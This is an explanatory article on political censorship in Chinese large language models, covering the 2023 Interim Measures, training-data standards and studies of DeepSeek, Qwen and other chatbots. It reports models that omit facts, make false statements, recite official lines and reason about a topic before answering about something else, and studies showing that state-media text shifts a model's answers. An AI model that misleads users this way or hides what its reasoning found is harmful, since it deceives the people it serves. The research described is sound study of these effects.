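# Censorship in Chinese large language models: why single forbidden answers are hard to patch, and how regulators respond

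## What Chinese law forbids a chatbot to say, and why a chatbot says it

Censorship of large language models in China aims to keep chatbots from producing political statements that the state prohibits. A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of existing text, which lets it write answers to questions. Chinese rules hold the provider, the company that offers the model to the public, responsible for what the model writes, including about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the leadership of the Communist Party. Providers train their models to avoid these subjects and add filters, but the chatbots still produce forbidden answers.

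In January 2025 a Reddit user asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. According to PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025), the app named the photograph "Tank Man", gave its date and broke off after the words "during the Tiananmen". It then displayed the message "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The question had not mentioned the square or the year. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, asked about the square's historical significance and received an account of the massacre, which the service then deleted and replaced with the same message. DeepSeek still deletes answers. *The answers that disappear* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) describes a test on 17 November 2026 in which researchers asked it whether Weibo,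 a Chinese social media site, deletes feminist posts. The service found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them before the text vanished.

In each case the model could answer, and another part of the service intervened late. Why can't the company that built the model simply remove the answer? And if no provider can promise that a forbidden answer will never appear, what can a regulator do, short of keeping the service offline? According to one account, Chinese regulators suspend a chatbot until it complies reliably, but it is an open question how far the public record supports this.

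### How a model composes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Models memorise some passages word for word, but pre-training does not store facts by topic. Whatever a model retains about 1989 is spread across billions of weights that it also uses to form grammatical sentences and write about unrelated subjects, such as cooking.

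Post-training then shapes how the model answers. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs, to bring the model into line with their content rules, which include refusing certain requests. Both steps make some answers more likely and others less likely.

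Likelihood matters because a chatbot normally draws its words by lot. For every next token the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

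where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, ran DeepSeek's R1 model at 1.3, the value that the company's documentation recommended for general conversation. Suppose that at some point in an answer a harmless word has a probability of 90 per cent at a temperature of 1, and a word that leads into forbidden territory has 10 per cent. At 1.3 the second figure rises to about 16 per cent. A temperature close to zero would make the model pick the top-scoring token nearly every time, so that the same question would get nearly the same answer. It would not settle the matter, since a new wording of the question produces new scores.

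Tests show that a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen, the chatbot of the e-commerce company Alibaba, five times in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. One answer denied that he had been dismissed and described a normal rotation of cadres. The other four cited the official announcement of his removal and reports of an extramarital affair. Random word choice may not be the only cause, because the service also searched the web and may have found different pages each time. Yu reports in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* that in early 2024 two Chinese models occasionally reversed their positions on a political statement when the only change was a new chat window.

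Some answers hardly vary. For its report *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots. On human rights and the political system, it got almost identical replies however it phrased the question. Asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek gave two nearly identical answers, neither of which named her. The organisation suspected that the replies came from an official database. Heavy post-training could have the same result, by putting nearly all the probability on one reply. Either way, providers can make a model predictable on the questions they have prepared for, but the other questions remain a problem.

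### Deleting a post and patching a model

A forbidden post on Weibo is stored at a particular address. A censor who finds it can delete it permanently for every reader and use software to search for copies. The work never ends, because people keep writing new posts.

A chatbot generates a forbidden answer from its weights when a user asks a question, so there is no stored text to remove, and it can make the same statement again in other words. Yu contrasts this with social media and search results, and traces the danger to training data that contains speech critical of the Party. Ablove and colleagues add that a model can hallucinate, or produce false statements in fluent prose. It could therefore invent a scandal about a Party leader in reply to a question that looked innocent, even if its training data were perfectly clean.

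With enough users, even rare failures happen every day. Ablove and colleagues cite a figure of more than 600 million users of language models in mainland China in 2024. If each user asked one question a day and one answer in a million broke the rules, the country's chatbots would give about 600 forbidden answers a day. The error rate is invented for illustration, but any rate above zero would produce forbidden answers given enough questions.

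When a provider learns of a forbidden answer, it can apply a patch, which is a change that stops one identified forbidden output through a new filter rule or a small amount of further training. For the question about the grocery bags, the provider might add "Tank Man" to the phrases its filter looks for, or train the model to refuse that question. Either patch would probably stop the answer the Reddit user saw. It is much less certain that either would stop an answer about the same picture if the question instead described it as the one Jeff Widener of the Associated Press took from the sixth floor of a hotel.

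### The regulator and the 2023 rules

China has no comprehensive AI law, as DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) notes, and its rules for chatbots are spread across several laws and regulations. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the duty to filter content to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and to provisions on online content from 2020, both of which predate the country's first public chatbots built on large language models. The rules written specifically for chatbots are the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023.

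The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures with six other bodies, including the ministries for public security, education and industry. Article 16 leaves each department to supervise chatbots within its own field. The CAC also has provincial offices, and the one in Shanghai carried out special enforcement actions to bring generative AI companies into compliance, according to the November and December 2025 issue of *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird.

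Article 4 contains the political core. Anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service must adhere to the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve virtues, which runs from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendship. The article then prohibits content that

- incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- endangers national security and interests or damages the national image;
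- incites secession or undermines national unity and social stability;
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
- contains violence, obscenity, or false and harmful information.

The list ends with anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. Some of these bans would be familiar in many countries, but the ban on content that "damages the national image" is unusual and has no clear limit. It might cover an accurate account of a famine or a mine disaster. The same article requires providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content. A provider can hardly satisfy both demands when asked about the events of 1989, and judging by how the services behave, the bans almost certainly take priority over accuracy.

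Article 9 holds providers responsible for breaches as producers of online content. This treats them as authors, whereas a social media company might claim to be only a host. The article makes no exception for output that the provider did not want or foresee. Other articles require services that can sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register, require providers to correct illegal output, and let the authorities suspend a service in serious cases.

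Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public within mainland China, and Article 22 extends this to companies that offer a model through a programming interface. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public are exempt, and Confino (2023) reported in *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I* that products for use in other countries are too. But when Ablove and colleagues ran their questions from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, four of the five services they studied consistently blocked the same questions in all three places. Providers that run a single service for all users seem to apply the domestic rules abroad as well.

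The Interim Measures still apply to ordinary questions and answers. In July 2026 the CAC and four other bodies brought in separate rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社 reported in *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) that those rules exclude question-answering services, work assistants and teaching tools that involve no sustained emotional interaction.

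### The forbidden subjects

Article 4 lists kinds of harm and does not mention Tiananmen. People outside the companies and the government learn which subjects are censored mostly by asking chatbots questions and seeing what they leave out.

The best-known forbidden topics are past events that embarrass the Party. In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues put 80 questions to five services in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. When asked in Chinese what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 or what "May 35th" means, four of the five blocked the question every time. "May 35th" is a coded way to write June 4, the day of the killings. In some runs, DeepSeek also declined to explain the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 economic campaign, which ended in famine.

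Even praise or plain facts about living leaders can be blocked. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model wrote a neutral sentence naming Xi Jinping, but the service replaced it with a content security warning. The sentence doesn't clearly violate any part of Article 4, and Alibaba was presumably guarding against what might follow the name. Mockery is even riskier. In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen had no tolerance for Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear to which internet users compare Xi.

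Territorial and ethnic questions are different because the state has a position it wants people to hear. The German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek in Chinese about Taiwan's elections, diplomatic ties, political parties and possible conflict. The chatbot ignored three of the questions and answered the one about parties with the slogan that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. Reporters Without Borders got long replies about Xinjiang. Qwen's output dismissed reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation", and output from Ernie, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, attributed them to hostile forces. A provider can therefore fail on these subjects if its model contradicts the official line, or even if it gives a balanced answer instead.

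The restricted topics also include movements that the state has suppressed and the people in them. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, lists the 2019 Hong Kong protests and China's prisoners of conscience among these topics. None of the three chatbots that Reporters Without Borders tested would discuss the life of Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. When the organisation asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, it displayed the names of several scientists, but the whole text vanished as soon as the letters "Liu" appeared.

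Breaking news is the hardest subject to prepare a chatbot for. In July 2025 a scandal broke over hundreds of children with lead poisoning from food that contained industrial pigments. At its height, Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek about the case. DeepSeek gave assurances that the government was investigating, and when asked follow-up questions about who was responsible, it only repeated those assurances in vaguer terms.

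No public document lists all these subjects, so researchers have to reconstruct the list. Qiu and colleagues used the archive of China Digital Times, which preserves articles that Chinese censors have removed. They found 646 topics, each the subject of at least one suppressed article. The largest groups are the Covid-19 pandemic and public health, with 103 topics, and specific incidents and disasters, with 92, while only 19 topics concern history. This suggests that the famous taboos are a small part of what censors deal with from week to week. The archive is only a rough guide to what chatbots censor. When Qiu and colleagues put the topics to DeepSeek's R1 model, it returned an error or a blank response for 12 of them, and for another 72 its answer contained none of the topic's key terms. They detected no censorship of topics in technology and the environment, although censors had removed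 articles on them. Counting key terms also misses any answer that repeats the terms and then recites the official line.

Providers do not seem to share one list either. Ablove and colleagues found that Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 versions of their questions at least once, while Doubao, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, blocked only 14. Part of that gap may reflect refusals by the models themselves, which the count excludes, but both companies work under the same Article 4. The forbidden subjects also change. A chatbot could safely describe Qin Gang as the serving foreign minister until his fall in July 2023. A model whose training text ended that spring would keep doing so until its provider retrained it or wrote a rule for his name.

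## Filtering the training data

A provider's first chance to keep a forbidden subject out of a chatbot is when it chooses the text the model will learn from. Two national standards, both in force since 1 November 2025, describe how Chinese providers should select and clean this text. The main one is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its companion, GB/T 45652-2025, is the same agency's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), which covers only training data.

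"Safety" in these titles covers censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule as well as people's physical safety, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the companion's draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024).

Both documents are recommended standards, so providers are not legally required to follow them. But providers have to document how they control content when they apply to launch a chatbot. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft of the main standard, suggested that the standard might become binding in practice. Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the final version, so its requirements are presumably ones that large companies thought they could meet.

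### What providers have to check

The main standard lists 31 risks in an appendix. The first eight, under the heading of core socialist values, closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Most of the others concern discrimination, unfair business practices and the rights of individuals. Text that contains any of the first 29 risks counts as "illegal and unhealthy information", and the provider has to look for it at several stages:

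1. Before collecting anything, the provider examines a random sample from each source. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the provider may not collect from that source.
2. After collection, the provider samples the text from each source again and applies the same 5 per cent limit. It may not train on text from a source that fails.
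3. If the provider uses foreign text, it must combine it with domestic text in a reasonable proportion, which the companion standard applies to each training batch. Neither standard gives a ratio. "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.
4. The provider then filters all the text. It can use keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and manual checks to remove illegal and unhealthy information.
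5. Finally, it tests samples of the filtered data. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96 per cent must pass. Software checks at least 10 per cent of all the data, and 98 per cent of that must pass. Each type of data, such as text or images, needs its own samples.

The keywords come from a library of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates at least once a week. The library must include at least 200 entries for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These quotas account for only 2,500 entries, and the provider decides how to fill the rest. Keyword matching cannot distinguish an official denunciation of a protest from a sympathetic account of it, since both use the same words. A classifier is more likely to separate them because it uses the surrounding text.

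The companion standard is stricter about the smaller datasets that providers use in post-training, which must contain no known risk content after filtering.

Providers can run all these tests themselves or hire an outside agency, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that almost none had hired one. Bit Wise also cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies could train on forbidden text and hide it from regulators. CSET's introduction to the main standard questions whether the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. The pass marks are therefore better evidence of what the authorities want than of what is in any provider's data.

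### "Safe in, safe out"

According to Bit Wise, Chinese industry analysts call the reasoning behind these rules "safe in, safe out", meaning that a model trained without unwanted content will not produce it. The companion standard's introduction makes the same assumption, stating that training data "directly determines" how safe the output is.

Filtering the training data could plausibly work, because pre-training makes a model more likely to write the kind of text it has seen. It would also avoid the main weakness of a patch, since rewording a question cannot draw out a fact the model never learned.

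The standards don't require providers to remove everything, though. CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for training, contains roughly 190 million documents in Chinese. If 2 per cent of them failed the automated check, the collection would still pass with almost 4 million faulty documents. Many of those would involve copyright, privacy or other nonpolitical matters, but a small remainder can be enough to teach a model about a subject. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing knowledge during pre-training, notes that a model's prediction errors on a filtered topic fall quickly when even a few documents about it get through.

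A provider could set its filters more tightly, but it would lose more useful text. Under the 5 per cent rule, it cannot use any of an encyclopaedia that has forbidden content in 6 per cent of its articles, even though the other 94 per cent are harmless. Removing single documents is less wasteful but has a similar problem. Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models can learn from short passages within documents, so a filter that removes whole documents must discard a lot of harmless text to catch them. If a 600-page history of China's economic reforms has one paragraph on the killings of 1989, the provider must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole book.

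Foreign-language data adds to the work of filtering. The companion standard requires separate keyword libraries and classifiers for each language in the data, and a check that text keeps the same meaning when translated. A list of Chinese code words for June 4 will not catch references to it in an English newspaper archive. Providers can hardly leave English out, since so much scientific and technical writing is in English.

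### Experiments that remove a topic

Several research groups have removed a topic from a model's training data and measured what the model still knew about it. None of the experiments described here removed a Chinese political subject, so they are only indirect evidence about censorship.

The most successful filter removed knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded the 8.42 per cent of pre-training documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The resulting model did no better than chance on one test of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Attempts to teach it the missing material through further training on some 300 million tokens largely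 failed.

This shows that "safe in, safe out" can work for a specialised subject. Chinese politics is probably much harder to isolate, because the names of Party leaders appear in news reports, biographies, business stories and the state's own publications, whereas articles about dangerous viruses use technical words that seldom appear elsewhere. Even in biology, keywords were imprecise. In the last stage of training, the word list flagged 9.36 per cent of documents, and a classifier labelled nearly half of those acceptable.

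Models can also learn part of a missing subject from the text that remains. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check, then tested how they ranked the legal replies to the first check they saw. Their first choice matched the human player's move in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models with ordinary training, so the models trained without checks had learned most of what makes a good reply from other moves.

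Chess follows fixed rules, but a model has no such rules for deducing a death toll or a prisoner's name. Permitted sources do contain clues, however. Official Chinese histories mention "political turmoil" in 1989 and the fall of the Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, that June. A model could infer from these that something serious happened in Beijing, even if its training data included no account of the shootings.

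Another of Marosi and Antal's chess models shows what can happen when inference fails. It was trained on games with checks, but not on the replies to them. When its king was in check, the model gave 48 per cent of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2 per cent for a model with ordinary training. Despite the gap in its training, it still produced ordinary-looking moves that broke the rules. A chatbot whose training data contained nothing about 1989 would likewise still answer if someone asked who sent the troops into Beijing. It might name the wrong leader, which could be worse for the provider than the truth.

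A model can also relearn a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Marosi and Antal reduced documents on the programming language Rust to 3 per cent of their usual share in the training text of a model with 7 billion weights. The model still predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. When the researchers put the missing documents back, the model made up half of that difference with 2.1 per cent of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. Smaller models trained without Rust, astronomy or Chinese documents recovered with almost as small a share of the data. A stricter filter may not help much. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers removed biology from a small model's Wikipedia training text and then taught it the subject again, which took 325 training steps after weak filtering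 and 350 after strict filtering.

These results matter for any provider that keeps updating its model with recent text. Each new batch can meet the 98 per cent pass mark and still contain some documents on a subject the provider had previously removed, and the model would need few of them to learn what it had missed.

Web search makes the problem worse, because it gives the model facts that its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave their models a scientific abstract with the answer to each. The filtered models performed well. Many Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, search the web before they answer. Filtering the training data doesn't affect what they find online, so the provider also has to control the search results or the answer.

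### Alibaba's case for looser inputs

Alibaba asked for lighter rules on training data while the standards were still in draft. In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, the company argued that regulators should avoid excessive control of inputs to leave room for technological development. It said providers could handle the remaining risks by restricting output and remedying problems afterward. Alibaba accepted that training data should not violate national security, personal privacy or trade secrets.

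Alibaba had an obvious commercial interest in this, as Chinese developers already struggled to find enough good text. The experiments still give its argument some support. Filtering removes a lot of text but is only partly effective, and a provider needs controls on output whether it filters or not. However, Alibaba's exception for national security could be very wide, since an official could easily argue that an account of the 1989 killings threatens national security.

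Alibaba's other argument, made in a February 2024 white paper, is weaker. The company attributed most of the risk to users who deliberately provoke bad answers, but its chatbot, Qwen, had trouble when researchers simply asked who leads China.

The final standards did not adopt Alibaba's approach. They kept the limits on training data and added controls on output, including banks of test questions for the finished model.

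### Adding the official version

Text included in the training data can also serve censorship. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examined how text that the Chinese state scripts or curates affects a model's answers. They searched CulturaX for documents that shared distinctive five-word sequences with such text and found 3.1 million, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

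State media from countries other than China also end up in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 118 million state media articles extracted from FineWeb, another large collection of web text.

To test the effect of such material, Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They chose it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*). After training on only 6,400 state-coordinated documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the documents had made no difference.

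The original model called China an autocracy when the researchers asked in Chinese. After further training on 64,000 documents, it replied that China was "not an autocratic country" and described its system as a people's democracy. The added documents were enough to change the answer, without any training to refuse questions or rewards for praising the Party.

The researchers caution in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. The same 6,400 documents would probably have had a smaller effect if scattered through the original training data.

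Official articles in Chinese also influenced answers in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems. Critical articles in other languages might likewise influence answers in Chinese, which would be a problem for a provider that filters its foreign text less carefully than its Chinese text.

Waight and colleagues then tested commercial American models for the same tilt by asking them identical political questions in Chinese and English. Nine human raters judged which answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions, and they chose the Chinese-language one in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. According to Osmonbekov, the figure was 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. Those models are now old, but the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones, including DeepSeek's, and report that the findings held.

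The comparison between languages is weaker evidence than the Llama experiment, since the companies do not disclose their training data and their post-training may also differ by language. Still, it is consistent with a model picking up the slant of the text available in each language. Chinese censors have already removed much of the critical writing from the domestic web, so a provider that trains on domestic text gets material favourable to the Party without filtering anything. The rule that providers must mix domestic text with foreign text may strengthen this effect, whether or not that was the intent.

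Tilting a model's answers toward the government is still not enough for a Chinese provider. In roughly one comparison in five, the retrained Llama model's answer was no more favourable to the government than the original's. A provider whose chatbot departed from the official line on Xinjiang that often would be in serious trouble.

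## Training the model to refuse or repeat the official line

Post-training gives a provider more direct control, because it trains the model on the answers themselves. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, list two ways to add censorship at this stage: supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers, and preference training, which rewards some answers over others. Developers everywhere use both, for instance to make a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A Chinese provider can also use them for questions about 1989.

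### Examples and rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, staff write questions and the answers the company wants, or have another model draft them. For a question about Beijing in June 1989, the example answer might be an apology and an offer to change the subject. Training then makes each word of that answer more likely after the question. Since the model uses the same weights for every question, its answers to similar questions change too.

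Chinese companies don't publish the political examples they train models on, but an experiment shows how few a model may need. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples plus a few questions about Taiwan with censored answers. They then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. After training with ten censored examples, the model censored 82 per cent of its answers, and with 30 examples it censored 95.5 per cent. When all ten examples ended in the same sentence of apology instead of varied replies, the rate was 98.5 per cent. The model's scores in mathematics and science changed little.

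The training was cheap, but it also led the model to censor answers on sensitive Chinese subjects that the examples had not mentioned. On questions about physics, chemistry and biology, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning it normally wrote before answering, a habit it had picked up from the censored examples. A provider might welcome the broader censorship, but the skipped reasoning could make its product worse.

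The next step is usually reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and a scoring system rewards those that fit the company's rules. The scorer is often another model, which developers have trained on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may learn to write strange text that happens to score well. If training under this penalty worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* would be

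*p*(new)(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*(old)(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*)

where *r* is the reward, *β* sets the strength of the penalty, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. Suppose a model gives a frank answer about 1989 nine times in ten and refuses the rest of the time. If a refusal earns 5*β* more reward than a frank answer, training cuts the share of frank answers from 90 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the difference is 10*β*, the share falls to about one answer in 2,400. A bigger reward makes the forbidden answer rarer, but no finite reward brings its probability to zero. The sum also assumes that the scorer recognises a forbidden answer whenever it sees one.

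### Five kinds of censored answer

Post-training can teach a model to do more than apologise. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* distinguishes "hard" censorship, a complete refusal, from "soft" censorship, an evasive or deflecting reply. The soft kind includes several different things, and it helps to separate them:

- Refusal: when Naseh and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 model to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it answered, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."
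- Deflection: Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, offered Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a practical plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When they changed the city names to Chinese ones, it pointed them to official channels instead.
- Omission: Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), asked a Chinese model about internet censorship. The answer did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law".
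- False statement: a Chinese model in the same study described the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.
- Recitation of the official position: asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

A user can recognise a refusal, but someone who has never heard of the Great Firewall is unlikely to notice when an answer leaves it out. The false statement about Liu Xiaobo could come from a gap in the training data rather than deliberate training. Deliberate training seems more likely when the falsehood matches the official line. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed.

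Providers have some choice between these methods. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, explains in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) that the test for launching a chatbot accepts either a refusal or an answer within official limits. Studies that count only explicit refusals, as Yadav and colleagues do, therefore measure only part of the censorship.

### Nine models and 145 questions

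Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote 145 questions, each asking for basic information about a person, event, organisation or law. They drew the subjects from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015.

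Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, although the researchers could not complete that many for Ernie Bot at every setting. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the essential facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist whom the authorities had arrested. The results for questions in Chinese were:

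| Model | Country | Tested | Refusals (%) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36 | 22 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32 | 18 |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | US | 2023 | 3 | not measured |
| GPT-4 | US | 2023 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | US | 2023 | 1 | not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0 | 6–7 |
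| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0 | 8 |

BaiChuan refused most often but was seldom completely wrong when it answered. DeepSeek refused less and made far more serious errors, so ranking the models by refusals alone would make it look better than it is. According to the supplement to Pan and Xu's paper, BaiChuan gave the most refusals to questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and few to questions about the country's leaders, policies and historical events. The other Chinese models had similar patterns.

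These figures could reflect deliberate training, but Chinese models might also refuse more because decades of censorship had already shaped their training data. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the models the same questions in English, which should have removed most of the difference if censored Chinese text were the whole explanation. All the models refused more in Chinese, but the effect of language was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. GPT-4o's answers in Chinese lean towards Beijing, yet it refused almost none of the questions in Chinese, so slanted data can evidently change what a model writes about China without making it refuse.

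Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 questions on subjects that people in China can discuss within limits, including Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and their answers were about as long as those of most American models. They probably didn't refuse the other questions because they were less capable or more likely to refuse in general. The comparison is less useful for ruling out censored training data as the cause, because Chinese websites also cover permitted subjects at length. A model's training data could contain a lot about the 1911 Revolution and almost nothing about the 2011 protests in the village of Wukan because censors removed the reports from Wukan.

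The refusals are better evidence of deliberate training than the errors, because Pan and Xu accept that some errors may come from gaps in the data. But they queried the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so a filter, rather than training, could have produced some of the refusals.

Pan and Xu stress that their study does not establish that regulation caused the difference. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one in a version from before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, which suggests that regulation may have played a part. But ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which might explain its openness just as well. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so BaiChuan's 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to the chatbots people use today.

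### DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ

Researchers can check whether a refusal comes from the model by downloading its weights and running it without the company's service. Naseh and colleagues studied the downloadable version of R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a chain of thought before its final answer.

The researchers collected questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They removed any that three American models judged unsafe. Otherwise they would have counted ordinary safety refusals as censorship. Even OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83 per cent of an earlier collection of prompts on Chinese politics, many of which asked for something harmful. The researchers then kept the 10,030 remaining questions that R1 censored.

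R1 recited the official position in reply to 97.3 per cent of these questions and refused to answer the other 2.7 per cent. A test that looked only for refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. The researchers selected the 10,030 questions because they were censored, so these percentages don't show how often R1 censors. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects. R1 censored every answer on 66 of the subjects and more than 90 per cent of the answers on another 20. It censored least on the Great Leap Forward, at two-thirds of answers.

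When R1 censored an answer, it left its reasoning blank. This suggests that DeepSeek trained it on sensitive questions paired with ready-made replies and no reasoning. The small Qwen model in the Taiwan experiment learned to skip its reasoning from examples like these.

A comparison with V3, an older DeepSeek model, is stronger evidence that the censorship came from post-training. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pre-trained model as V3, so both had learned from largely the same text, yet V3 censored only 13.4 per cent of the 10,030 questions. That figure exaggerates the difference, since the questions were chosen because R1 had censored them. But R1's censorship rate on the fresh questions was also far above V3's, and censored pre-training data can hardly explain that gap.

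Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, from the same period, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, most of them about the killings of June 1989. In one case, the model recounted the protests, the army's arrival and the many deaths in its reasoning, then declined to give a summary in its final answer. QwQ may also have given slanted or incomplete answers, which this count excludes. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own chat website. Both companies were subject to the same rules, but DeepSeek had trained much of its censorship into the weights, whereas Alibaba apparently relied on controls in its service.

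The researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that Chinese censors had deleted and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no sign of censorship in the results. Training had apparently taught the model to react to questions about these subjects, but not to requests to summarise or translate texts about them.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

R1 does sometimes reason about a sensitive subject, so researchers can compare its reasoning with its answer to see what was left out. Qiu and colleagues did this in their audit of 646 topics, asking R1 in Chinese to comment on each. In the 72 cases where the answer contained none of the topic's key terms, the reasoning had contained at least one. R1 had started on the right subject and then written about something else. This never happened with 20 control topics, such as the assassination of Shinzo Abe, the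 former Japanese prime minister.

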